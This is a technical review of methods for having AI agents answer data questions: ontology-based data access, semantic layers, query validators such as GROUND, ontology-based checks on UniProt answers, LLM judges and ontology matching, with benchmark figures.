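No mapping produces a GlucoseResult directly, so a plain lookup would return nothing. In the first step, *rewriting*, the software uses the ontology to add the other ways something can be a GlucoseResult. Because MolarResult and MassResult are subclasses, the request becomes "anything that is a GlucoseResult, a MolarResult or a MassResult, with its standardValue". The domain axioms add other alternatives, such as anything taken from a patient, but no mapping here supplies data for those.

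In the second step, *unfolding*, the software replaces the terms with the database queries from the mappings. It also removes combinations that can never match, such as a result from hospital A with a value from hospital B. What remains is ordinary SQL, in which `||` joins two pieces of text:

```sql
SELECT 'A-' || id AS result, glucose * 18 AS value
FROM hospital_a
UNION ALL
SELECT 'B-' || id, glucose
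FROM hospital_b;
```

This returns 99 for each hospital, so the mean is 99 mg/dL instead of the meaningless 52.25.

The identifiers matter for the average because they keep equal values separate. According to Xiao and colleagues, most research on ontology-based data access treats the answers as a set, in which duplicates count once. If a request were only for values, results of 99, 99 and 120 would form a set of 99 and 120, with a mean of 109.5 instead of 106.

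Rewriting also restricts what the ontology can contain. W3C designed OWL 2 QL, a limited version of OWL, so that software can always turn a basic request into a single database query. It can't express some useful statements, such as that every glucose result is either a molar or a mass concentration. Even then, the rewritten query can become too large for a database to run, and much of the research has gone into shortening it.

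The software follows the mappings exactly, including any mistakes. If the builder had typed 1.8 instead of 18, every average would be wrong in the same way, and nothing would alert the agent. Correcting that one number would fix all the averages.

A missing mapping can also cause a silent error. *Ontology Based Data Access in Statoil* (Kharlamov, Hovland and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a small database of wellbores, the holes that oil companies drill. The sample request is for everything that has content, and the ontology includes the axiom that every wellbore has content. The software correctly returns three wellbores, though it can't identify their content. It omits a fourth, W2, whose content is recorded as "Oil", because no mapping classifies W2 as a wellbore or covers the content column. The answer is correct according to the mappings, but anyone looking for oil would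 miss W2.

### Geologists' queries at Statoil

Kharlamov and colleagues tested the approach at Statoil, the Norwegian oil company now called Equinor. Statoil had about 900 geologists and geophysicists, and its central data store had about 3,000 tables and views with 37,000 columns. Some tables had names like RCA_GRDENS. Geologists normally got data through ready-made query forms. If no form met their needs, IT staff had to build one, which took about four days on average.

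In the new system, a geologist selected terms from an ontology on screen, and software translated the selection into SPARQL and then SQL. A request for all rock cores that overlap a rock layer called Brent took eight ontology terms, while the SQL behind the existing form used seven tables, ten joins and 24 conditions.

The reported time saving is large but rests on little evidence. One IT expert estimated that a request of this kind would take a full day with the existing tools, compared with less than ten minutes in the new system. In a separate test, three geologists each tried nine tasks on a public petroleum dataset. They completed 84% of the tasks correctly and took about four minutes per task.

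The translated queries also had to run fast enough. At first, 17 of 60 test queries failed to finish within 20 minutes. Only four failed after the researchers gave the software extra facts about the database, for instance that one view listed every wellbore. Database experts had to confirm these facts, which added to the work of setting up the system.

Statoil had not put the system into everyday use by the time of the paper. Geologists who knew the subject chose the terms, so the results don't show how well an AI agent would choose them. But an agent would benefit from the same simplification, because it would have to find eight terms instead of seven tables and ten joins.

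### What the mappings cost

Kharlamov and colleagues wrote 75 mappings by hand but don't report how long this took. Hovland, Kontchakov and colleagues (2017), in *Ontology-Based Data Access to Slegge*, explain why writing mappings was difficult for one of Statoil's databases. Important documentation was missing or hard to obtain, and the database didn't fully follow any version of the industry standard behind it. The researchers relied mainly on 2,996 queries in the configuration files of an in-house tool. The largest query had 91 joins. They picked out the relevant queries, cut them into pieces that each matched a term of the ontology, and ended up with 180 mapping statements, each linking a class or property to the database.

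Software can also propose mappings automatically, but in Kharlamov and colleagues' test on the public petroleum data, the best tool answered only 19 of 443 queries perfectly. Company rules also limited which mappings were practical. At Statoil, each database had its own team that wrote all of its SQL, so a mapping that covered two databases cut across the teams' responsibilities. The researchers therefore wrote only one such mapping.

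The finished mappings did not cover everything the geologists wanted. Over four years, Hovland and colleagues collected 73 requests, of which 39 were outside the database's scope. Some concerned screen layouts or data entry, and others required data that Slegge didn't have. The team translated the remaining 34 into SPARQL, but most of the queries captured only part of the request.

The ontology stores each measurement in both a standard unit and its original unit, because conversion can hide suspicious values. A depth of 9999 feet looks like a placeholder for a missing measurement, but after conversion to 3,047.7 metres it looks like an ordinary depth. The published SQL for one request selects only depths recorded in metres, so it would leave out any depths recorded in feet without a warning.

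Much of the theory was unnecessary at Statoil. The most useful parts of the ontology were its hierarchies of classes and properties and its domains and ranges. Kharlamov and colleagues found no case that required reasoning about things known to exist but not recorded, like the test results of hospital C's patients. A company could therefore get much of the benefit from a fairly simple ontology, although it would still have to write the mappings.

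### dbt Labs' insurance test

A semantic layer can divide the work similarly for business data. The agent chooses measures and dimensions, and the software writes the SQL by fixed rules, so the same choices always produce the same query.

Ganz and Perigaud, who work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, compared this method with free SQL, in which the agent writes the whole query. They used 11 questions from data.world's insurance benchmark and ran each 20 times per method with two language models.

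| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, free SQL | Sonnet 4.6, semantic layer | GPT-5.3 Codex, free SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the layer covered | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Three that it could not express | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11 | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after adding three tables | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

The semantic layer failed on three questions because they required joins that its software could not express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*. GPT-5.3 Codex answered all three correctly every time in free SQL, so they weren't especially hard. At the accuracies in the table, the layer would do better than free SQL only if it covered more than about two thirds of the questions, and here it covered 73%.

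To remove the limit, Ganz and Perigaud asked a language model to make all 11 questions answerable by adding as few prepared tables as possible. It added three, which joined existing tables in advance (dbt calls such tables "models"). The layer could then express every question, but the new tables were built for these questions, so the scores of 98% and 100% may not carry over to others.

Free SQL improved as well, because the agents could also use the new, tidier tables. Sonnet gained 25.5 percentage points and GPT-5.3 Codex gained 19.6. Switching from free SQL to the semantic layer then added less, 8.2 points for Sonnet and 15.9 for Codex. The insurance schema was also small enough to fit entirely in the prompt, an advantage that free SQL would lose in a large company.

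### A refusal and a wrong number

These scores count a refusal and a wrong number equally as failures. Before the new tables, Sonnet was right in 142 of 220 runs with free SQL and in 160 with the semantic layer. Ganz and Perigaud argue that the remaining failures in free SQL usually look like plausible answers, while those in the layer look like error messages.

The difference matters because someone who sees an error knows to try another method or ask a colleague, but may put a plausible wrong number in a report. An agent can also respond to an error. Ganz and Perigaud recommend trying the semantic layer first and using free SQL only for questions the layer doesn't cover. By their figures, this would have raised Sonnet's score to about 92% and GPT-5.3 Codex's to 100% without any new tables. The agent could also warn the user when an answer came from free SQL.

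This strategy requires the layer's failures to be visible. Ganz and Perigaud's results don't establish their claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data". In a preliminary comparison with five runs per question, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only about 87% on the eight questions that the layer covered, roughly what it would score by failing one question every time. With the new tables, Sonnet still failed in four of 220 runs. Ganz and Perigaud don't report whether these failures produced error messages or wrong numbers.

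The claim is also open to doubt in principle. Ganz and Perigaud explain that the query is guaranteed to be correct if the agent picks the right measure and dimensions. Suppose a user asks for the premiums on policies now in force, and the agent picks the measure for premiums on all policies ever sold. The software will write correct SQL for the wrong measure and return a plausible number, which is a silent semantic error. The same error occurs if the agent picks the right measure but the measure is defined incorrectly.

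The layer prevents the agent from inventing a join or a formula, which probably accounts for much of its advantage. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* points out that an agent writing free SQL can attempt the three difficult questions because nothing alerts it to a problematic join. Testing the broader claim would require recording, for each failure, whether the user saw an error message or a wrong number, ideally on questions with several similar measures to choose from.

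### Definitions in the prompt and definitions that software enforces

A company can also let the agent write SQL and have software check each query before it runs. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) tested such a system on 100 questions about invented car dealership data. Pillai works for Cox Automotive, which serves the car trade, and designed both the system and the test.

GROUND gives the language model the approved measures, joins and filters, and a rule for which dealers' data the user may see. The model returns either a query or a refusal. A program then checks whether the query uses existing columns, the approved formula and joins, the required filters and the access rule. It also checks that the query counts the right things, for instance repair orders rather than the lines on each order. If a check fails, the program sends back a list of problems, and the model can revise the query up to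 three times.

Pillai compared GROUND with three simpler systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8:

| What the model received | Correct values | Required filter missing | Access rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table definitions | 0% | 78% | 78% |
| Descriptions of some tables and columns | 0% | 53% | 53% |
| Business definitions | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Business definitions and access rule, with checks | 95% | 0% | 0% |

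The two scores of 0% are due more to private business rules than to poor SQL. "Service revenue", for example, covers only closed repair orders for retail customers at active dealers, which no one could infer from the table definitions. Once the model had the business definitions, it always applied the required filters. But when a manager for the western region asked for a figure, it could still return data from other regions.

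Pillai concludes that definitions improve the figures but that only enforcement protects access. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the model with business definitions received the user's identity but not the rule for which dealers that user was allowed to see. Its 35% failure rate therefore doesn't show that models fail to follow access rules in a prompt.

The full system's results suggest that the model followed the access rule mostly because the prompt included it, not because of the checks. Only nine of the 82 questions that called for a query triggered a revision for any reason, so without the checks the model would have broken the rule on at most nine, counting only violations the checks can detect. Pillai didn't test a version with the rule in the prompt but no checks, which would have measured the contribution of each.

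Nine would still be too many if each exposed confidential data, so enforcement is worth having even when the model usually complies. Enforcement doesn't have to involve the agent. Two of the views in Statoil's Slegge database filter their rows by the user's privileges, so even a badly written query through them returns only permitted rows.

GROUND's counts of zero violations also need some caution because the same program checked and scored the queries. If it couldn't detect a violation, it would treat the query as compliant both times. Pillai therefore repeated the test on 271,718 real complaints to the US road-safety agency, with 40 questions and reference queries written by hand. GROUND got all the values right, compared with 68% for the model with business definitions alone, and again had no recorded access violations. When Pillai later ran these questions three more times, GROUND's accuracy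 was 97%.

The full system used about 10,700 tokens per question, five times as many as the model given only the table definitions, and took 7.8 seconds instead of 6.1. Most of the extra tokens came from the long prompt, since revisions were rare. Storing the fixed part of the prompt between questions would reduce the cost.

### Asking for a measure that doesn't exist

Pillai also wrote 40 questions designed to make GROUND fail. Sixteen requested plausible measures that nobody had defined, such as an "injury rate" or a "complaint severity index". GROUND's instructions listed some undefined measures to refuse, but these were deliberately left off the list, so the model had to detect that they were missing from the approved measures.

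Pillai ran GROUND three times with each of four language models. The program recorded no missing filters and no access violations in any run, but the models were less reliable at recognising when to refuse or ask for clarification:

| Model | Correct refusals or requests for clarification | Correct values | Queries that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 91% | 97% |
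| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71% | 25% | 63% |

These refusal rates were higher than without GROUND, especially for Llama, whose rate was only 12% without it. But with GPT-5.2 and Llama, about a third of GROUND's queries failed to run, more than in the simpler systems. For these models, GROUND enforced the rules but didn't make the answers more accurate.

In every run, Opus invented a measure for three of the 40 questions. For example, when a question asked for the year-over-year change in complaints, it wrote its own growth formula instead of refusing. The program can compare a query with an approved formula, but none existed here. Some users would probably have welcomed the answer, since the change is simple arithmetic on an approved count. Whether the agent should refuse depends on how strictly the company wants to control new measures.

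A semantic layer that writes the SQL itself would have stopped Opus from adding its own formula. Opus would have had to give up or choose an existing measure, and if it had chosen one that was merely similar, the query would again have returned a wrong number without raising an error.

A query can pass all the checks and still return nothing. This happened when an earlier version of GROUND received a question about gross profit in the fourth quarter of 2025 and searched for "Q4 2025" in a column that stored "2025-Q4". Pillai fixed this by adding a semantic-layer rule that queries must select periods by date, not by label.

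## Checking an agent's query against an ontology

GROUND compared each query with formulas, joins and filters that someone had approved for the purpose. A company that already has an ontology can check queries against the ontology's axioms instead. Allemang and Sequeda (2024) describe such a program, the Ontology-based Query Check, in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*. Both worked at data.world, which ran the original insurance test and uses the check in a product.

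### The Ontology-based Query Check

Suppose a user asks for all the policies that an agent sold, where an agent is again a person who sells insurance. A language model writes this query:

```sparql
SELECT ?agent ?policy
WHERE { ?agent soldByAgent ?policy .
        ?agent a Agent }
```

The ontology gives soldByAgent the domain Policy and the range Agent, so the query uses the property backwards. To detect this, the program replaces each variable in the query's patterns with a placeholder, which turns the patterns into ordinary triples. It then applies rules that check these triples for conflicts with the ontology. The domain rule finds a conflict because the subject of soldByAgent is an Agent, and Agent is neither Policy nor a subclass of it.

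Each rule has a template for explaining the conflict in English. The program sends the explanation and the faulty query back to the language model with an instruction to rewrite the query, without repeating the question or the ontology. It then checks the new query. If the query still fails after three repairs, the system reports that it can't answer the question.

| Rule | What it flags | Share of all flags |
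|---|---|---|
| Domain | A subject of the wrong class for its property | 4.7% |
| Range | A value of the wrong class for its property | 0.4% |
| Double domain | One subject with two properties whose domains conflict | 37.5% |
| Double range | One value of two properties whose ranges conflict | 0.1% |
| Domain and range | The value of one property used as the subject of another, where the classes conflict | 22.8% |
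| Undeclared property | A property that is not in the ontology | 4.3% |
| Two output rules | A query that returns internal identifiers instead of readable values | 30.3% |

On the insurance questions, GPT-4 with the check and repairs was right 72.55% of the time, gave no answer 8% of the time and was wrong about 20% of the time. Without the check, it was right 54.2% of the time in the earlier test. The repairs helped most with lists that needed five or more tables. GPT-4 got these right and passed the check at the first attempt in 17% of runs, and repairs raised its accuracy to 76%.

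These results are from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes on the same questions. Nearly a third of the flags came from output rules that only require a readable name or number in place of an identifier, which has little to do with what the data mean.

A more serious gap is that Allemang and Sequeda don't report how many correct queries the check flagged. Their figures suggest it flagged some. GPT-4's first query was correct and passed the check in 42.9% of runs, whereas the same prompt had produced correct answers in 54.2% of runs in an earlier test. If GPT-4 was equally accurate in both tests, the check flagged about one in five correct queries, though some of these may still have been correct after the repair. This estimate is rough because GPT-4's performance may have changed between the tests.

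The rules treat two classes as disjoint unless one is a subclass of the other, so the check would flag a correct query for insurance agents who also hold policies. Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that OWL doesn't support this assumption, but point out that ontology builders often leave out disjointness axioms they know to be true.

### Axioms as constraints

The standards allow this use of axioms but don't require it. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026) defines the information a domain or range gives about the data and leaves open whether an application uses it for inference or for finding errors.

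W3C has a separate language for constraints called SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. A SHACL *shape* describes what the data about a thing must look like. In the introductory example of W3C's *SHACL Core* (2026), a person's employer must have the class Company, and a person may have only the listed properties. The validator uses a closed-world reading, so it reports an employer with no stated class. It also reports a birth date, which is not a listed property.

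SHACL checks data, so it suits agents that write data as well as read it. In *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026), one language model builds a knowledge graph from documents, and a second corrects it using the list of SHACL violations and the original sources, repeating until no violations remain. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, check the data earlier, as the agent enters it. Their agents can add to a chemistry knowledge graph only through tools generated from its ontology, and these tools check each entry.

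People write SHACL shapes knowing that a program will reject whatever violates them. People who publish an ontology may have intended its axioms only to describe the data or support inference, so a check that treats those axioms as constraints can raise *false alarms* by flagging correct answers.

### A test on protein data

Orzechowski and colleagues measured the errors that such checks catch and the false alarms they raise. They gave seven language models 210 questions about UniProt, a public knowledge graph of proteins, and ran each question three times. The models ranged from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to smaller open-weight models, and each could explore the graph with SPARQL queries before answering. The researchers knew the right answers because they had generated each question from a template and paired it with a reference query. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 included a query that the checks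 could examine, and about 15.5% of those 3,383 were wrong.

The researchers compared ontologies from three sources. The first was UniProt's own expert-written ontology, unmodified. The second came from a program that counted which classes each property connects in the data and allowed any pattern that occurred at least five times. The third was Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote ontologies from the same counts and a sample of the data. Because Opus might remember UniProt's published ontology, the researchers also had it write three ontologies from counts in which meaningless codes replaced all the names.

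The same software turned every ontology into checks on classes, domains, ranges, disjointness and undeclared terms. When a check raised a flag, the agent could revise its answer once. A revision could *fix* a wrong answer or *corrupt* a correct one. For comparison, the researchers retried every query that returned nothing and had each agent's own language model judge its answers.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Answers fixed | Answers corrupted |
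|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 28 | 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 3 | 1 |
| Model-written ontologies, masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Retry if the result is empty | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 40 | 83 |

The expert ontology's check flagged correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (16.8% versus 18.9%). If 25 of 100 answers were wrong, the check would flag about 5 of them, along with about 13 of the 75 correct answers. Someone who investigated all 18 flags would find 5 errors and miss the other 20.

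In general, if w is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the check flags and f the share of correct answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = cw / (cw + f(1 − w))

Here about 27% of flags would be right, compared with 25% for random flagging. A check beats random flagging only if c is larger than f, and for the expert ontology the two are nearly equal. On the real answers, the expert ontology's flags were right 1.6 percentage points more often than random ones (95% confidence interval −2.3 to 6.3), so it may have had no advantage.

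Flags from the data-derived ontology were right about 30% of the time, nearly twice the rate for random flags, but they caught fewer than one in ten wrong answers. Orzechowski and colleagues mention that Google requires the tools that check its programmers' code to keep false positives below 10%. None of the ontology checks came close to meeting that limit on these answers.

### Where the false alarms came from

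To find the causes, the researchers switched on the expert ontology's axioms one type at a time. Checks on classes alone flagged 3.1% of wrong answers and 0.6% of correct ones. Adding domains and ranges raised those figures to 8.0% and 8.8%, so the checks then flagged correct answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The remaining flags came from the rule that the ontology must declare every term, which raised the most false alarms but also caught the most errors. The disjointness axioms made no difference, because other checks had already flagged every answer that violated them.

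Two people also examined 32 false alarms from UniProt and three other public graphs. They agreed that 17 came from terms missing from the ontology. For example, if an ontology of places doesn't declare a population property that the data use, every correct query for a city's population raises an alarm. They attributed another 11 to the closed-world reading.

Some published ontologies also contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology defines the values of a property called maximum as a particular type of decimal number, but all 139 values are integers. It also limits five properties to one value each, but some items in the data have two. Such contradictions could cause false alarms, but neither reviewer attributed any of the agreed cases to them. Omissions seem to matter more. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, leaves out four properties that its data use at least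 15,000 times each. The check based on this ontology flagged 63% of Sonnet's correct answers about Rhea.

The check did worst on a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94% of which used different identifiers from the ontology, mostly renamed versions of its terms. For the six models with enough answers to compare, the check flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 of the ontology's terms to the identifiers in the data, the false-alarm rates rose to 70% to 85%. Presumably, more of the ontology's axioms applied once the check recognised the terms, and the data broke many of those axioms too.

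Checks that look up facts in the database can avoid this problem. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested simple rules on SQL queries written by GPT-4o. One rule flags a search for "Complete" in a column that contains only "Completed". The rules raised no false alarms but caught only 6.5% of the wrong queries.

### Errors that the checks missed

Orzechowski and colleagues also planted thousands of faults in correct queries, including 245 *changes of meaning*, such as replacing a minimum with a maximum or a count of all rows with a count of distinct ones. Checks against the expert, data-derived and masked model-written ontologies caught none of these, as one would expect, because the altered queries were still well-typed. Flagging queries at random, at the same rate as the expert ontology's check, would have caught about 45% of them.

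One of the ontologies that Opus wrote with the real names caught 25.7% of the changes of meaning, but it also flagged 29.4% of correct queries, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Most of the agents' own mistakes were also well-typed. Two reviewers classified 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and agreed on the type of error in 41. In 21, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it used the wrong filter or scope. As an example of a wrong path, Orzechowski and colleagues describe a question about who founded Dublin and a query that returns people born there. All the classes fit, because founders and natives are both people. The reviewers thought almost none of these errors could be detected from structure, even with a perfect ontology.

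These checks don't use the user's question, so they can't detect when the query answers a different one. *PV-SQL* (2026) uses patterns in the question's wording to generate constraints that the SQL must satisfy. This could catch some queries that change the question's meaning, although the program covers only certain patterns and relies on a language model for the rest.

### A language model as judge

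A language model can compare the question with the answer directly. In the UniProt test, the judge read the question, the query, its results and the agent's answer. It caught 40% of wrong answers and raised about as many false alarms as the expert ontology's check. Of the answers it flagged, 31% were wrong, about twice the rate for answers flagged at random. The researchers also gave Claude models 41 of the planted changes of meaning to judge, and the models caught all of them.

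Acting on the judge's flags nevertheless made the answers worse. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a check on accuracy:

change in accuracy = (TP × FR − FP × CR) / A

TP is the number of wrong answers flagged, and FR is the share of those that the agent fixes. FP is the number of correct answers flagged, and CR is the share of those that the agent corrupts. A is the total number of answers. With the judge, agents fixed 40 answers and corrupted 83, which lowers accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points over the 3,383 answers. With the expert ontology, they fixed 28 and corrupted 5, which raises accuracy by about 0.7 points.

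The difference comes mainly from how the agents responded to false alarms. When the judge flagged a correct answer, the agents changed it to a wrong one about 18% of the time, compared with 1% when the ontology check flagged one. The judge gave a reason based on the question, and a model may be more likely to act on that than on an error message about a property's domain. Hong and colleagues found that language models tend to change a correct query when told that it contains an error. In their tests, asking GPT-4o to correct the output of a stronger SQL system lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. The judge's flags may therefore be more useful as warnings to a person than as instructions to the agent.

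The ontology's detailed explanations also added little. When the researchers replaced them with "Please re-check your answer", agents fixed 20% of the flagged wrong answers instead of 28%, but turned fewer correct ones into wrong ones. The registered comparison showed no difference in accuracy, though the test was too small to rule out a difference of about three points per flagged answer. In either case, checking took little compute or time, but a retry after a flag from the expert ontology took a median of 66,000 tokens and 46 seconds.

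### Earlier checks on the same answers

Orzechowski and colleagues also applied the Ontology-based Query Check to these answers, using the rules as printed in the 2024 paper. All eight rules together flagged 88% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. This test is partly unfair to the output rules, which flag identifiers, because many of the UniProt questions ask for identifiers. Without the output rules, the other six flagged 35% of wrong answers and 22% of correct ones. Of the answers these six flagged, 22% were wrong, compared with 17% for the study's own check based on the same ontology. This is some evidence for the original rules, but their false-alarm rate is still high.

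*SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for a system that queries biological databases. The system's validator compares each query with a schema derived from the data and sends any errors to the language model. Accuracy fell when Smeros and colleagues removed the validator. In the UniProt test, however, the validator flagged a larger share of correct answers (6.5%) than of wrong ones (5.5%).

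The results may differ because Smeros and colleagues used older models, which probably wrote more invalid queries. Their validator also reported syntax errors and failed executions, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure the value of the schema alone. An agent that has already run its query and looked at the results will have corrected many of those errors before the check begins.

### The same ontologies as prompt text

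The researchers also put the ontologies in the agents' prompts, without any checks:

| Language model | No ontology | Expert ontology | Data-derived ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
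| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

Average accuracy rose from 65% without an ontology to 70% with the expert one and 72% with the data-derived one. Most of this gain came from Gemma, and the Claude models gained little or nothing. The two-point difference between the ontologies was statistically significant, but on Rhea only the two weakest models clearly did better with the data-derived version.

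The strong models may have needed little help because they already knew UniProt. Without access to the graph, Sonnet wrote a correct query from memory for 54% of the questions. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet also answered every question about the private graph correctly without an ontology, probably by exploring the graph. When the researchers replaced all the names in Rhea with codes, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 28 points, which fits Fitch and Kurtz's finding that readable names matter a lot.

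Giving an agent an ontology to read and then checking its answers against the same one seems wasteful. Checking against the expert ontology caught 14 percentage points fewer wrong answers when the agent had read that ontology than when it had read the data-derived one. Agents that have read an ontology probably avoid the errors that its axioms can expose. A developer could instead give the agent the data-derived ontology and check its answers against the expert one. With one retry, this raised average accuracy on UniProt by one point, but it lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on a graph of company data by 3.8 points.

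### What the design favours

The data-derived ontology had a built-in advantage over the expert one because it came from the same data that the agents queried. It allows any simple pattern that occurs at least five times in that data. The main statistical comparisons also used the planted faults, and the researchers used the same counts to choose many of these faults. The data-derived ontology caught 22 percentage points more than the expert one of the faults that swapped one class, property or item for another of a different type. For swaps between closely related terms, the difference was too small to establish.

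The planted faults were also unlike the agents' real errors. About 80% of the planted faults made the query return nothing, so retrying queries that returned nothing caught more of them than any single ontology did. The same method caught only 2.5% of the agents' real wrong answers. The real answers are therefore better evidence of how the checks would perform in use, although most of the study's registered claims don't use them.

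Even the real answers may not be typical, because the questions came from templates and the best models got nearly all of them right. On 170 questions that people wrote about UniProt, Sonnet was right only 12% of the time. The expert ontology's check flagged 34% of wrong answers and 12% of correct ones, which is clearly better than chance. But on 101 similar questions about Rhea, the check flagged 42% of wrong answers and 42% of correct ones.

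The favourable results for model-written ontologies depend heavily on which model wrote the ontology. Opus's ontologies raised false alarms on an average of 10% of the untouched correct queries, while those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8 did so on about 60%. Results also varied among the three ontologies that Opus wrote with real names. Two of them flagged fewer than 7% of the real answers that were correct, and the third flagged 24%.

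Orzechowski and colleagues used each expert ontology exactly as published. A developer would find it in that form online, but a careful company could correct it before using it. They didn't rerun the check after adding the missing terms to UniProt's ontology and correcting its faulty axioms. They also didn't test constraints that people had written specifically for checking queries, such as rules about units or plausible values. Rhea would be an easy place to start repairs, since declaring four properties might remove many of its false alarms.

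## Matching one schema or ontology to another

Two organisations rarely use the same ontology, so an agent that combines their data can misread it even if each ontology prevents that misreading within its own organisation. Hospital A's ontology might have a class called GlucoseResult, while hospital B's has one called BloodSugarTest. An agent that needs data from both has to find out how the two classes relate.

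*Ontology matching* is the task of finding which terms of two ontologies correspond. The result is a set of *correspondences*, each consisting of two terms, a relation between them and a confidence from 0 to 1:

```
A:GlucoseResult   =   B:BloodSugarTest   0.93
A:MolarResult     <   B:BloodSugarTest   0.71
```

*Ontology matching* finds correspondences between the classes of two ontologies. A correspondence marked "=" means the two classes have the same members, and "<" means every member of the first also belongs to the second. *Schema matching* is the same task for the columns of two databases. Developers can then use the correspondences to write mappings.

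### How a matcher works

A *matcher* is a program that proposes correspondences. According to *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), matchers use the names of terms, their place in the hierarchy, the data filed under them and the axioms about them.

In one standard test, matchers compare 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy. That makes about nine million possible pairs, about 1,500 of which are in a reference list drawn up by people. A matcher therefore starts with a quick search for candidates, usually pairs with similar names. It scores each candidate more carefully, for example by checking whether the neighbouring terms also resemble each other, and then selects which ones to keep.

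Two measures describe the result. *Precision* is the share of proposed correspondences that are in the reference list, and *recall* is the share of the reference list that the matcher found. The *F-measure* combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

How a matcher selects pairs can matter as much as how it scores them. An early version of the matcher in *Open Ontologies* (2026) kept 12,557 candidates on the anatomy test, with a recall of 0.85 but a precision of only 0.10. The developers then allowed each term only one partner, using *stable matching*, which pairs terms so that no two would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners. They also required more similar names and reduced a pair's score if only the names supported it. Precision rose above that of any other system the developers knew of, but recall fell to 0.73 because some correct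 pairs have dissimilar names.

The last step is to repair logical contradictions. Suppose hospital B's ontology has a class SerumGlucose, which is a subclass of BloodSugarTest, and a matcher proposes these two correspondences:

```
B:SerumGlucose     =   A:MolarResult   0.90
B:BloodSugarTest   =   A:MassResult    0.75
```

Every SerumGlucose would then be both a molar result and a mass result. Hospital A's ontology rules this out, so the class SerumGlucose could have no members. A set of correspondences is *coherent* if merging the two ontologies creates no such impossible class. A repair program restores coherence by removing correspondences, typically those with the lowest confidence. Here it would remove the second correspondence, which is incorrect.

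Repair finds only the errors that contradict an axiom, so it would not remove a match between the two insurers' different senses of soldBy. Many matchers don't repair their output. In the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative's 2025 anatomy test, only four of 11 systems produced a coherent set of matches, and all four were versions of one program, LogMap (OAEI, 2025).

### Several matches in one query

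A query usually depends on more than one correspondence. To calculate average glucose by ward for the past month, an agent has to match the columns for the result, the ward and the date. If each match is 90% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. With ten matches it falls to 35%. Errors may not be independent, though. A matcher that misunderstands a whole table might get all three columns wrong together, which makes it more likely that all three are right the rest of the time. Depending on how the errors overlap, the chance for three matches lies between 70% and 90%.

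Even a correct correspondence may not be enough. The two glucose columns match as concepts, since both hold the concentration of glucose in blood, so a matcher could reasonably propose `A:glucose = B:glucose` with a confidence of 1. An agent that relied on this would make the original averaging mistake again. It needs a conversion rule:

```
B:glucose  =  18 × A:glucose
```

A simple equivalence between two terms cannot express the factor of 18. OAEI's *Complex track* (2026) covers *complex correspondences*, which can combine terms logically or include functions that transform values. For example, an accepted paper in one ontology might correspond to a paper whose decision is "acceptance" in another.

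Programs are still poor at finding complex correspondences. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two systems completed that year's complex track. Only a system called Matcha took part in one group of tasks, and when evaluators compared its proposals with an expert list by hand, none of its complex correspondences was right. On the other tasks, Matcha's F-measure ranged from 0.09 to 0.59 under one scoring method, which gave partial credit for a similar structure. For now, someone will probably have to write conversion rules by hand, as the N3C project did for its 52 variables.

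### The 2025 evaluation campaign

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers on common tests since 2004. Its 2025 campaign had 20 systems and 12 tracks. The table gives precision and then recall for LogMap, a classical matcher that uses names, structure and logic, and for Agent-OM, which uses agents based on a commercial language model.

| Track | LogMap | Agent-OM | Highest F-measure |
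|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, mouse and human | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.96, 0.88 | Matcha: 0.95, 0.93 |
| Conference organisation | 0.76, 0.56 | 0.64, 0.59 | ALIN: 0.62, 0.68 |
| Circular economy | 0.50, 0.91 | 0.47, 0.84 | LogMap |
| Digital humanities | 0.39, 0.82 | 0.88, 0.31 | Matcha: 0.67, 0.71 |
| Archaeology in four languages | 0.31, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.30 | Agent-OM |
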